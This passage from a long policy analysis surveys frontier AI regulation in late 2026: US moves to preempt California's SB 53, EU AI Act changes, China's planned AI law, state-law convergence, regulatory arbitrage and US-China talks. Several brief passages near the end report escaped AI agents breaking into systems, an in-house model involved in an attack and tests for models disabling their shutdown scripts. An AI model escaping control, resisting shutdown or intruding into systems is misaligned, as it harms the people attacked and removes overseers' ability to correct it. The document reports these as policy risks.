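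A court would probably read the ban as covering SB 53, although California could argue that the law's obligations already exist and so are not "new." A ban on enforcing such laws would do little if it spared every existing law, and the sponsors' own summary, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), names SB 53 as a target. Clearer wording would avoid a lawsuit over this question.

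On that reading, California would lose its published frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and summaries of internal risk. It would keep CalCompute, its public computing cluster, and probably its whistleblower protections, because the preempted area covers disclosures by developers rather than by their employees. The bill has no whistleblower protections of its own. *Congress moves at tech pace*, the commentary mentioned earlier, found that the June draft had protected workers across the industry with rights they could not sign away, and that the sponsors dropped these protections in July. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* makes the same complaint.

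The federal duties would be stronger in most respects than the ones they replaced. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which SB 53 leaves to the companies. Large developers would need an annual independent audit. The biggest ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their models' benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long breach could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million in California.

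The bill also partly closes SB 53's gap for rich laboratories with few sales. Under the bill, a developer counts as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. A company with $60 million in sales and $1.2 billion in AI spending would therefore owe the heavier federal duties but only the lighter California ones. A laboratory with no sales would not owe the heavier duties under either measure.

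Unlike California law, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a new finding, and a company that defied an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day. Federal officials would have no other legal way to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The June export order against Anthropic would have been harder to justify under such a law, although officials could still have cited the risk that a foreign military would get the models.

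Section 9 would preempt state laws immediately, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements that replace them. Courts could also strike down parts of the federal scheme. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it a bold bet to displace state laws when the federal version might not survive judicial review. If judges struck down the federal duties but left section 9 in force, frontier developers would have fewer duties than they have now. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence that makes preemption apply only while the federal duties remain in force.

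The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but the sponsors' summary mentions no power to lower them. Officials might therefore be unable to bring a small but dangerous developer under the law as models become cheaper to train.

### California's own offer to step aside

SB 53 already lets developers follow a federal rule instead of California's, but only for incident reporting. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's and it is intended to detect or reduce catastrophic risk. Once a developer tells Cal OES that it intends to follow the designated rule, California treats the developer as meeting the state's reporting duty for as long as it follows that rule.

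Designating a federal rule under SB 53 is more durable than preemption for two reasons. A developer that breaks the designated rule also breaks SB 53, so California's attorney general can still sue. And if Congress weakens the federal rule, Cal OES must withdraw the designation, which brings the state duty back. For example, if Congress adopted the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline without its preemption clause, Cal OES could designate it and companies would file one report instead of two. If a later Congress extended the deadline to 60 days, the state duty would return.

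If Congress preempts SB 53 outright, federal law overrides the statute and the clause has no effect. The clause also does not cover safety frameworks, so companies would still have to write a separate document for each government or, more likely, one document that satisfied both.

### The Senate draft and the November plans

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a tougher bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises Reuters reporting that the draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, but nobody had published the text, so its exact effect on SB 53 is unknown. Who would run the safety tests was still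 in dispute.

By the end of the month the talks had stopped. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told Semafor that the committee could now vote on a bill only in the "lame duck", the weeks between the November election and the new Congress (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). In October, the committee's top Democrat, Maria Cantwell, released her own framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Her plan may matter more than the stalled draft, since Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

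In the House, Trahan has been revising the FRONTIER Act. Targeted News Service's *Trahan Releases Updated FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026) reported a new summary on 19 November, with the full text to follow. The House plans of November would reportedly keep state laws that are stronger than the federal one. The federal law would then set a minimum, as Congress has done for wages, and California could add to it. SB 53's whistleblower rules would survive, and the state could still write a stricter reporting duty. Its weaker provisions would matter less because companies would have to meet the federal standard anyway. Lawyers would argue over which law is "stronger" when the two require different things, such as a quick short report and a slower detailed one.

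| Proposal | Effect on SB 53 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly; threatens lawsuits and loss of funds | SB 53 still in force |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Suspends its duties for developers for three years | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Ends most of its disclosure and reporting duties, with no time limit | No recorded vote; under revision |
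| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overrides it to an unknown extent | No published text; talks stalled |
| House plans, November 2026 | Keeps the parts that are stronger than federal law | Summary released, full text to follow |

### The midterms and the veto

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to an Associated Press count cited in Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). The new Congress starts on 3 January 2027, and any bill still pending then expires. H.R. 9925 was referred to two House committees in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Unless it passes before the new Congress starts, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, with Trahan in the majority and Obernolte in the minority.

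The election made Congress less likely to override state laws and put little in their place. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) predicts that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act will pass in the first few months of 2027, and that it will include mandatory testing, government approval for the most powerful models, and narrower preemption of state laws.

The difficulty is getting the president to sign a law. On Hashim's early figures, Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, which seems within reach. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that Trump still opposed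 regulation. Hashim thinks the defeat could change his mind, partly because AI companies are softening their own opposition. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues instead that only a light-touch law can survive the veto.

Congress may pass a federal standard or deadlock, and a deadlock would leave SB 53 in place. Democrats have little reason to accept broad preemption in return for a weak federal law, and Trump can refuse a strong one. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, but allows that a federal standard could come. A federal law, if one passes, would therefore most likely adopt some of SB 53's duties and make them stricter. Until then, SB 53 will be the main US rule for frontier models, though it is a state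 law that officials have barely used.

### What the EU delayed and what it kept

The Digital Omnibus, the EU's July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, is a good test of the Act's durability. It delayed the high-risk rules by 12 or 16 months but did not change the duties for systemic-risk models. It also tightened the Act with a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

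In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, called for a two-year pause that would have covered the rules for general-purpose models as well as those for high-risk systems. The Commission refused, then proposed the high-risk delay four months later. Only a few companies owe the systemic-risk duties, and they could already use the Code of Practice to comply. The high-risk rules were just as binding, but they were vulnerable because thousands of businesses were still waiting for the standards.

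An EU regulation can be amended only if the Commission proposes a change and Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, agree on the same text. The Council normally needs the votes of 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Omnibus went from proposal to law in about eight months, so the procedure protects a rule only as long as the institutions disagree about changing it. Repealing Chapter V would be much harder while the Commission is preparing cases against two of the largest developers.

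The Commission can weaken the rules more quietly by raising the compute threshold through a delegated act. Parliament or the Council can block such an act, but only within three months, or six if they extend the period. If the threshold rose tenfold to 10^26 operations, the estimates given earlier suggest that Mistral's, Moonshot's and Alibaba's models would lose the presumption of systemic risk, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's would keep it. That would spare more frontier developers than anything in the Omnibus, although the Commission could still designate individual models as posing systemic risk.

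Pressure from Washington is more likely to affect how the EU AI Act is enforced than what it says. Vice President JD Vance attacked Europe's AI rules at a summit in Paris in February 2025. That December, after the Commission fined X under the Digital Services Act, the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most associated with that law, from entering the country. Help Net Security expects the AI Office's new powers to add to tension with the large US developers. Commission officials who want to avoid a trade dispute can't rewrite Article 55, but they can let a case drag on for years or settle for mild commitments, and nobody outside the Commission can make it impose a fine.

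This pressure may now ease a little. Smith and two co-authors think the midterms could bring the United States and Europe closer, and an opposition Congress is less likely to support reprisals over a law that resembles its own bills. However, the president will still largely control trade policy.

### The Chinese AI law that keeps slipping

The legislative plans of the State Council, China's cabinet, for 2023 and 2024 included submitting a draft AI law to the standing committee of the National People's Congress. The 2025 plan dropped the draft and included only legislative work on the healthy development of AI. The government didn't publicly explain the change. It may have worried that a general law would slow an industry it was trying to build up, or that the technology was moving too fast for a statute.

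AI legislation returned to the agenda in 2026, when the justice minister, He Rong, said at the legislature's annual session that the government would speed up research on it. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, went further and promised to accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, as well as separate laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical rules for AI's entire life cycle. Caixin added that China still has no national law specifically on AI.

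Officials have not published a draft or a date, so nobody outside the government knows how the law would treat frontier risk. The phrase "entire life cycle" would cover training, which the Interim Measures cover only if the developer offers a public service, but it could mean no more than checks on training data. In 2024 a group of Chinese scholars proposed an unofficial draft that put extra duties on "critical AI", including foundation models above certain levels of computing, parameters or use. If the official law adopted something similar, China would for the first time have binding safety duties based on a model's size. But Wang's agency exists to promote economic growth, and the announcement came at a press conference on the new five-year plan, so safety may not be the law's main purpose.

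A bill normally goes through three readings in the standing committee, so passing a law before 2028 would be fairly quick. The law would be harder to change than any of the rules China has now, and could set much larger fines than a ministry can set in its own rules.

### Relying on Chinese guidance

TC260 can revise the Framework without a legislative vote, a formal reason or a transition period, so it can keep up with the technology, as it did with agents.

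The same freedom makes the guidance hard to rely on. A Chinese company might spend a year building a test for loss of control because version 3.0 emphasises it, only for version 4.0 to move the subject back to a short entry under ethics. The company would then have paid for a test that its competitors skipped, and it would have no claim against anyone. Following the guidance is also no defence if the CAC later decides that a model was unsafe. A signatory to the EU's Code is in a better position, because the Commission has to take its compliance into account and updates normally come with notice.

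So far TC260 has expanded its treatment of severe risks, including loss of control, and has not scaled it back. A company could reasonably expect TC260 to keep covering these risks, but that depends on the Chinese leadership's priorities.

China's binding rules are fairly easy to revise too. The CAC published a strict draft of the Interim Measures in April 2023, then issued a much softer final version in July that no longer covered organisations that don't serve the public. The Measures are still titled "interim" more than three years later but have lost no force. An American-style override is very unlikely, because no higher or lower government competes with the CAC as Congress does with California. The main weakness is that officials can leave a risk out of the required tests, as they have with weapons.

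### Whether a weak law that lasts is better

Supporters of SB 53 can point out that Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, whereas SB 53 has been in force for eleven months. A modest rule gives opponents less reason to attack it, and companies that have already built systems to comply with it may come to defend it.

The trade-off depends on how long each law lasts and how much it reduces the risk. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1%, a weak law cuts it to 0.9% and a strong law cuts it to 0.5%. The weak law prevents about one percentage point of risk in ten years, and the strong law does so in two. A strong law that Congress overrides after three years would therefore do more good than a weak one that lasts a decade, and the advantage grows if the danger is greatest in the next few years. Some harms also can't be undone, so a strict rule that stopped one developer from publishing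 dangerous weights in 2027 would have been worth having even if Congress abolished it in 2028.

A strict law isn't necessarily fragile, either. The EU's systemic-risk duties are much more demanding than SB 53, but the Omnibus left them unchanged because they applied to few companies and were ready to use.

The effect of overriding SB 53 also depends on what replaces it. Overriding it with nothing in its place would be a loss, but the FRONTIER Act would impose stricter duties. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely copies SB 53's, including the thresholds, but widens the weapons route to cover cyber weapons. Congress could start from a modest statute that companies had already adapted to, which probably made the stricter bill easier to write. However, a permanent federal law would spread SB 53's narrow definition to the whole country, and the states could no longer correct it for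 the companies that build the models.

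## Convergence, coordination and regulatory arbitrage

The rules for frontier AI are partly converging. New York and Illinois have copied most of SB 53, and the federal bill that would override all three laws also uses SB 53's definitions. The regimes now name nearly the same dangers, and several impose similar duties, but developers' conduct has changed less than the legal texts have. Where the rules still differ, a company can engage in regulatory arbitrage by choosing where or how to develop or release a model so that lighter rules apply. Governments have only begun to coordinate against this.

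### Agreement on the dangers

The EU, California and China all list weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes this as an emerging global consensus, because leading American companies test for the same dangers. Copying from the EU can't explain China's list, since TC260 warned about AI that copies itself and seeks power ten months before the EU finalized its Code of Practice.

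Naming the same risks is weak evidence of agreement, because a government can easily add a sentence about pathogens to a risk catalogue without treating the risk as a priority. Chinese regulators still put control of information first. A shared test with a shared pass mark would be much stronger evidence, but none of the three regimes has written one into its rules.

### How New York and Illinois borrowed from California

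New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53. That version was much stricter than SB 53. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought the Act close to SB 53. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this a remarkably rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", the spread of California's rules to other places.

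Some differences between the two laws survived, and Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, warned that they could affect companies trying to comply with both. For example, New York requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. If an event qualifies in both states, a company will probably send both the same report within 72 hours, so New York's deadline may in practice become the national one.

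Illinois then enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two laws. It also reserves AI regulation to the state, so Chicago couldn't write its own rules. The table's Illinois dates and penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

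| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
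| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes, with wider internal reporting |

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and finds that they share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) goes further, saying that the laws appear to be "an intentionally coordinated set" that moves American rules towards something comparable to the EU's AI Act.

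The Illinois audit is the closest American equivalent to the Code's outside evaluators, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors will confirm whether companies comply with their own standards. If a company's framework allowed it to release a model that helps novices grow pathogens, an Illinois auditor could find that the company had followed its framework, while the AI Office could tell the company that the framework was too weak.

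California may close that gap first. On 18 November 2026, Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight, emergency power for the state to shut AI down and a cap on recursive self-improvement (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). The EU has no equivalent of that cap. But Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the proposal depends on the next governor and the legislature.

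The same text has also spread to federal proposals. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the federal draft of June 2026 closely tracked the three state laws. In the same week, OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the state laws into federal law and then override the states, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes as "reverse federalism". A company subject to several states' laws benefits from a single federal rule, particularly if it already meets the main requirements.

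### Laws modelled on company policies

The duties spread quickly partly because companies had invented them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* traces the idea to September 2023, when Anthropic published the first policy that tied safeguards to dangerous capabilities. METR, which had worked on it, proposed the format to other developers later that month. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 20 companies promised to write such policies, including the Chinese developers Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The EU's Code then made these policies an official way to meet a legal requirement, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act required them by law.

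CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees a consensus forming around published safety frameworks but also finds disagreement over definitions and scope. It is easier to agree on requiring a framework because each company sets its own thresholds. Two laws can both require a framework with risk tiers and still allow one developer to set its top tier far above another's. The Shanghai framework and DeepSeek's new policy use the same format, but no Chinese law requires developers to adopt it.

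### One framework for two regulators

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed the Code and fall under SB 53, so each needs a safety framework for both the EU and California. METR's sample framework draws on both texts and shows that one document can serve both purposes. A company's document would need to cover harmful manipulation for the EU, a risk SB 53 leaves out, and include the section on internal use that California expects.

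California can enforce the promises in a published framework, so a company's lawyers might still prefer to give the AI Office a fuller version than the public one. Outsiders can't easily check whether this happens, because companies seldom publish the full version they send to the office. Anthropic, at least, keeps its SB 53 compliance framework separate from its older voluntary policy.

### What developers do

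By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework, but none of the three Chinese signatories had. Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) has since written one, as has DeepSeek, which had not signed in Seoul, so the gap in published frameworks is slowly closing.

Testing is further behind. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites a survey by Concordia AI in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations. It also cites a comparison of more than 40 Chinese and American policy documents, which found that American laboratories define and test for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese laboratories acknowledge the practice but have not adopted it systematically. Concordia's recent evaluation of DeepSeek is an exception, and it may push DeepSeek's competitors to publish similar figures.

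Western developers have also moved away from some commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy's promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It argued that a pause by one company achieves little if the others carry on. METR's policy director worried that replacing firm thresholds with softer ones could let risk rise gradually without anyone reacting. Anthropic did later postpone training its next model by two months, but customers and governments can't plan around restraint that a company is free to abandon.

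The evidence of convergence is therefore much stronger in paperwork than in conduct. A legal duty also makes the most difference to conduct, because a company that made the same promise in California, New York and Illinois would face three attorneys general if it broke that promise.

### Which rules spread and which ones companies can avoid

A company can cheaply adapt its documents, its filters and the list of countries where it sells a model to local rules. For example, it can add a filter to satisfy the EU's AI Office and leave it switched off in Brazil. Adapting the training is expensive, because a second training run for Europe would cost as much as the first. Rules that affect training therefore tend to protect people outside the jurisdiction that imposes them as well. When Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, users in every country got a model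 that was less capable of hacking.

Arbitrage works best under laws that depend on where or when a company releases a model. Companies could take four main routes, but the documented cases mostly involve other kinds of law.

**Training or keeping a model where no duty applies.** Moving the computers to another jurisdiction does little to avoid duties under any of the three regimes. The EU's rules depend on where a company offers the model, California's on who trained it, and China's Interim Measures on whom it serves. Keeping the model unreleased is much more effective, since the EU's duties become uncertain and China's Interim Measures don't apply. Laboratories do keep powerful models in-house, as OpenAI did with the research model that had a large role in the Hugging Face attack. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did so to avoid a rule, and companies have ordinary reasons to test a model before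 selling it, but the effect on supervision is the same whatever the motive.

The closest proven case of relocation concerns US export controls. Chinese companies that can't buy the most advanced American chips have rented computing power in data centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, describes new steps by the Commerce Department in mid-November to restrict that access too. Manus, an agent company, also moved from China to Singapore. These companies wanted chips or foreign investment and were not trying to escape a safety test.

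Developers have delayed or withheld models in the EU several times. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The licences for its Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models then withheld rights to the multimodal versions from people and companies based there. The main dispute was over privacy law and whether Meta could train on Europeans' posts. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model released in November 2024, excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea altogether.

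Neither example shows a company escaping the duties for systemic risk. Hunyuan-Large has 52 billion active parameters, and Tencent trained it on about 7 trillion tokens. The formula for pre-training compute gives 2.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the EU threshold. A developer that has withheld a model because of Article 55 itself is much harder to find. The largest companies are unlikely to do so, because the Code lets them release a model on the day they send in their report and they would lose a large market by staying away.

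A licence that excludes Europe also does little to keep an open model out, since anyone there can download it. The developer's duties then pass to whichever company builds the model into a product, and that company knows less about the model than the developer does.

**Staying under a threshold.** A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut it by 5 per cent to fall below SB 53's threshold and lose very little capability. Nvidia did something similar after the US limited chip exports to China in 2022. It sold a version of its A100 chip there with slower connections between chips, which kept it under the limit. The US tightened the rule a year later.

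No developer is known to have shortened a training run for legal reasons, but such a case would be hard to detect because the developer holds the records. Companies at the frontier have little reason to do this, since they need far more than 10^26 operations to stay there. It would suit a company just behind them, whose model could be nearly as dangerous.

**Publishing weights from outside a regime.** The Kimi models are a documented example of weights released in one jurisdiction being available in another. A person in San Francisco can download a model that solves 81 per cent of Moonshot's exploit tests, and California probably had no power to require anything of Moonshot before the release. Moonshot is a Beijing company that released its model from home, so this isn't arbitrage in the strict sense. Strict arbitrage would be an American company moving a project abroad to publish it, which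 remains only a possibility. The company would gain little from the move, because neither the EU's rules nor SB 53 depends on where the developer is based.

Keeping a model in-house is the most serious of the four because it is free and legal, and a company can benefit from it without intending to avoid regulation.

### The race argument

Opponents of strict rules often say that such rules bind only one side of a race. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a version of this argument in November, according to AsiaOne. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. Set out in full, the argument runs:

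1. Strict safety rules slow down the developers that have to follow them.
2. Rivals under lighter rules then catch up or take the lead.
3. The rivals' models are more dangerous, by enough to cancel what the rules achieved.
4. Strict rules therefore increase the total risk.

Whether a rule slows a developer depends on what it requires. Publishing a framework takes lawyers' time, and a test before release delays sales while the company continues work on its next model. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, so a single one-month delay would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. If a rule added a month to the development of every generation and rivals had no such rule, a four-month lead would disappear after four generations. Some safety duties also help the leader, because a company that has to secure its weights is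 less likely to lose its whole lead to theft.

There is good evidence at the company level for the claim that rivals would gain, since Anthropic gave this as its reason for dropping its promise to pause. The claim is a better argument for a common rule than for no rule, because a law that covers every developer in a market removes the advantage of ignoring it. The EU's duties, for example, apply equally to Alibaba and Google if both sell there.

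The claim is weaker than it sounds when applied between countries. Bessent also said that China was probably many years behind in making its own chips, which limits how quickly Chinese developers could use an opening. Moonshot and DeepSeek judge their releases partly by comparing them with rivals' models. If the leading closed models advanced more slowly, both companies' policies would also hold back their next releases, provided the companies followed those policies.

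Whether a rule lowers total risk also depends on how much worse the rival would be. Suppose the leader's model carries a 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe, the rival's would carry 2 per cent, and the rival has a 20 per cent chance of taking the lead. If only the leading model matters, the total is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 per cent. A rule that halves the leader's risk still lowers the total unless it raises the rival's chance of taking the lead above about 47 per cent. If the rival's model carried a 5 per cent risk, the total would start at 1.8 per cent, and the rule would increase it once the rival's chance passed about 29 per cent.

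People who accept the race argument usually have something like the 5 per cent figure in mind. The events of 2026 don't clearly support it. DeepSeek's safeguards did badly when attackers adapted their prompts, but most of the known break-ins by escaped agents involved American companies. A loss of control would be just as bad in either country. The argument is strong against a long, repeated delay that only one country imposes, but very weak against disclosure, security or testing before release.

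### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The obvious remedy for the fear that only one side will accept limits is for both to accept them. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out export controls on chips.

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington a few days later, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. Their statements are almost identical, but the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese version uses "AI". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts and likens the channel to the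 hotline that the nuclear powers use.

Neither text defines an incident. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said the talks there would cover a direct alert channel and the sharing of testing methods. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

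The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced no public answer to those questions. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This extends a November 2024 understanding in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement concerns armed forces, so it does not address the risk of a company's model escaping from a laboratory.

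An alert channel could still be useful without a treaty. If a Chinese developer's AI agent broke into an American hospital, the hospital's staff might spend days working out where the attack came from. A message from Beijing could shorten that to hours and reassure Washington that no one had ordered the attack. But Beijing would have to know about the break-in first, and neither China's rules nor SB 53 would reliably make a developer report it. The channel therefore depends on better domestic reporting duties.

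### International bodies and safety institutes

The table lists the main arrangements that cross the borders between the regimes, with what each one requires.

| Arrangement | Participants | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Nothing beyond the plan to meet |
| US–China incident channel | The two governments | No published duty to send an alert |
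| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and other countries that join | Its founding agreement binds states that ratify it; no known duties for developers |
| Network of AI safety institutes | The EU and nine countries, including the US and UK but not China | Nothing |
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies from several countries | Nothing enforceable |

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely home. On 6 November 2026 the standing committee of the National People's Congress voted to ratify the organisation's founding agreement (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Ratification is the only step in the table that creates obligations under international law. Such agreements normally settle membership, money and voting, and leave standards for later. Any standards would also apply to few of today's leading developers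 unless the United States joined, which Trump's opposition to global rules makes very unlikely. The organisation may matter more for countries that buy AI than for those that build it, especially if it spreads Chinese technical standards.

The safety institutes have done more practical work. They formed their international network in November 2024 and have run joint tests since, partly to check whether evaluators in different countries get the same result from the same model. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 was also joint. A shared method is useful even when it is voluntary, because officials who trust each other's results don't have to repeat every test. The AI Office would benefit more than most because its safety unit is small.

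China's institutes, including those that could test a Chinese model before its weights are published, are outside this network. Sharing test methods, as Bessent described, could be a way around this and would require less of either government than a treaty. American officials may hesitate, since developers can also use a good test of hacking ability to train models to hack. Loss of control is an easier place to start. Neither government gains if the other's models learn to disable their shutdown scripts, and Concordia has already tested DeepSeek for this behavior in a way American evaluators could repeat. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
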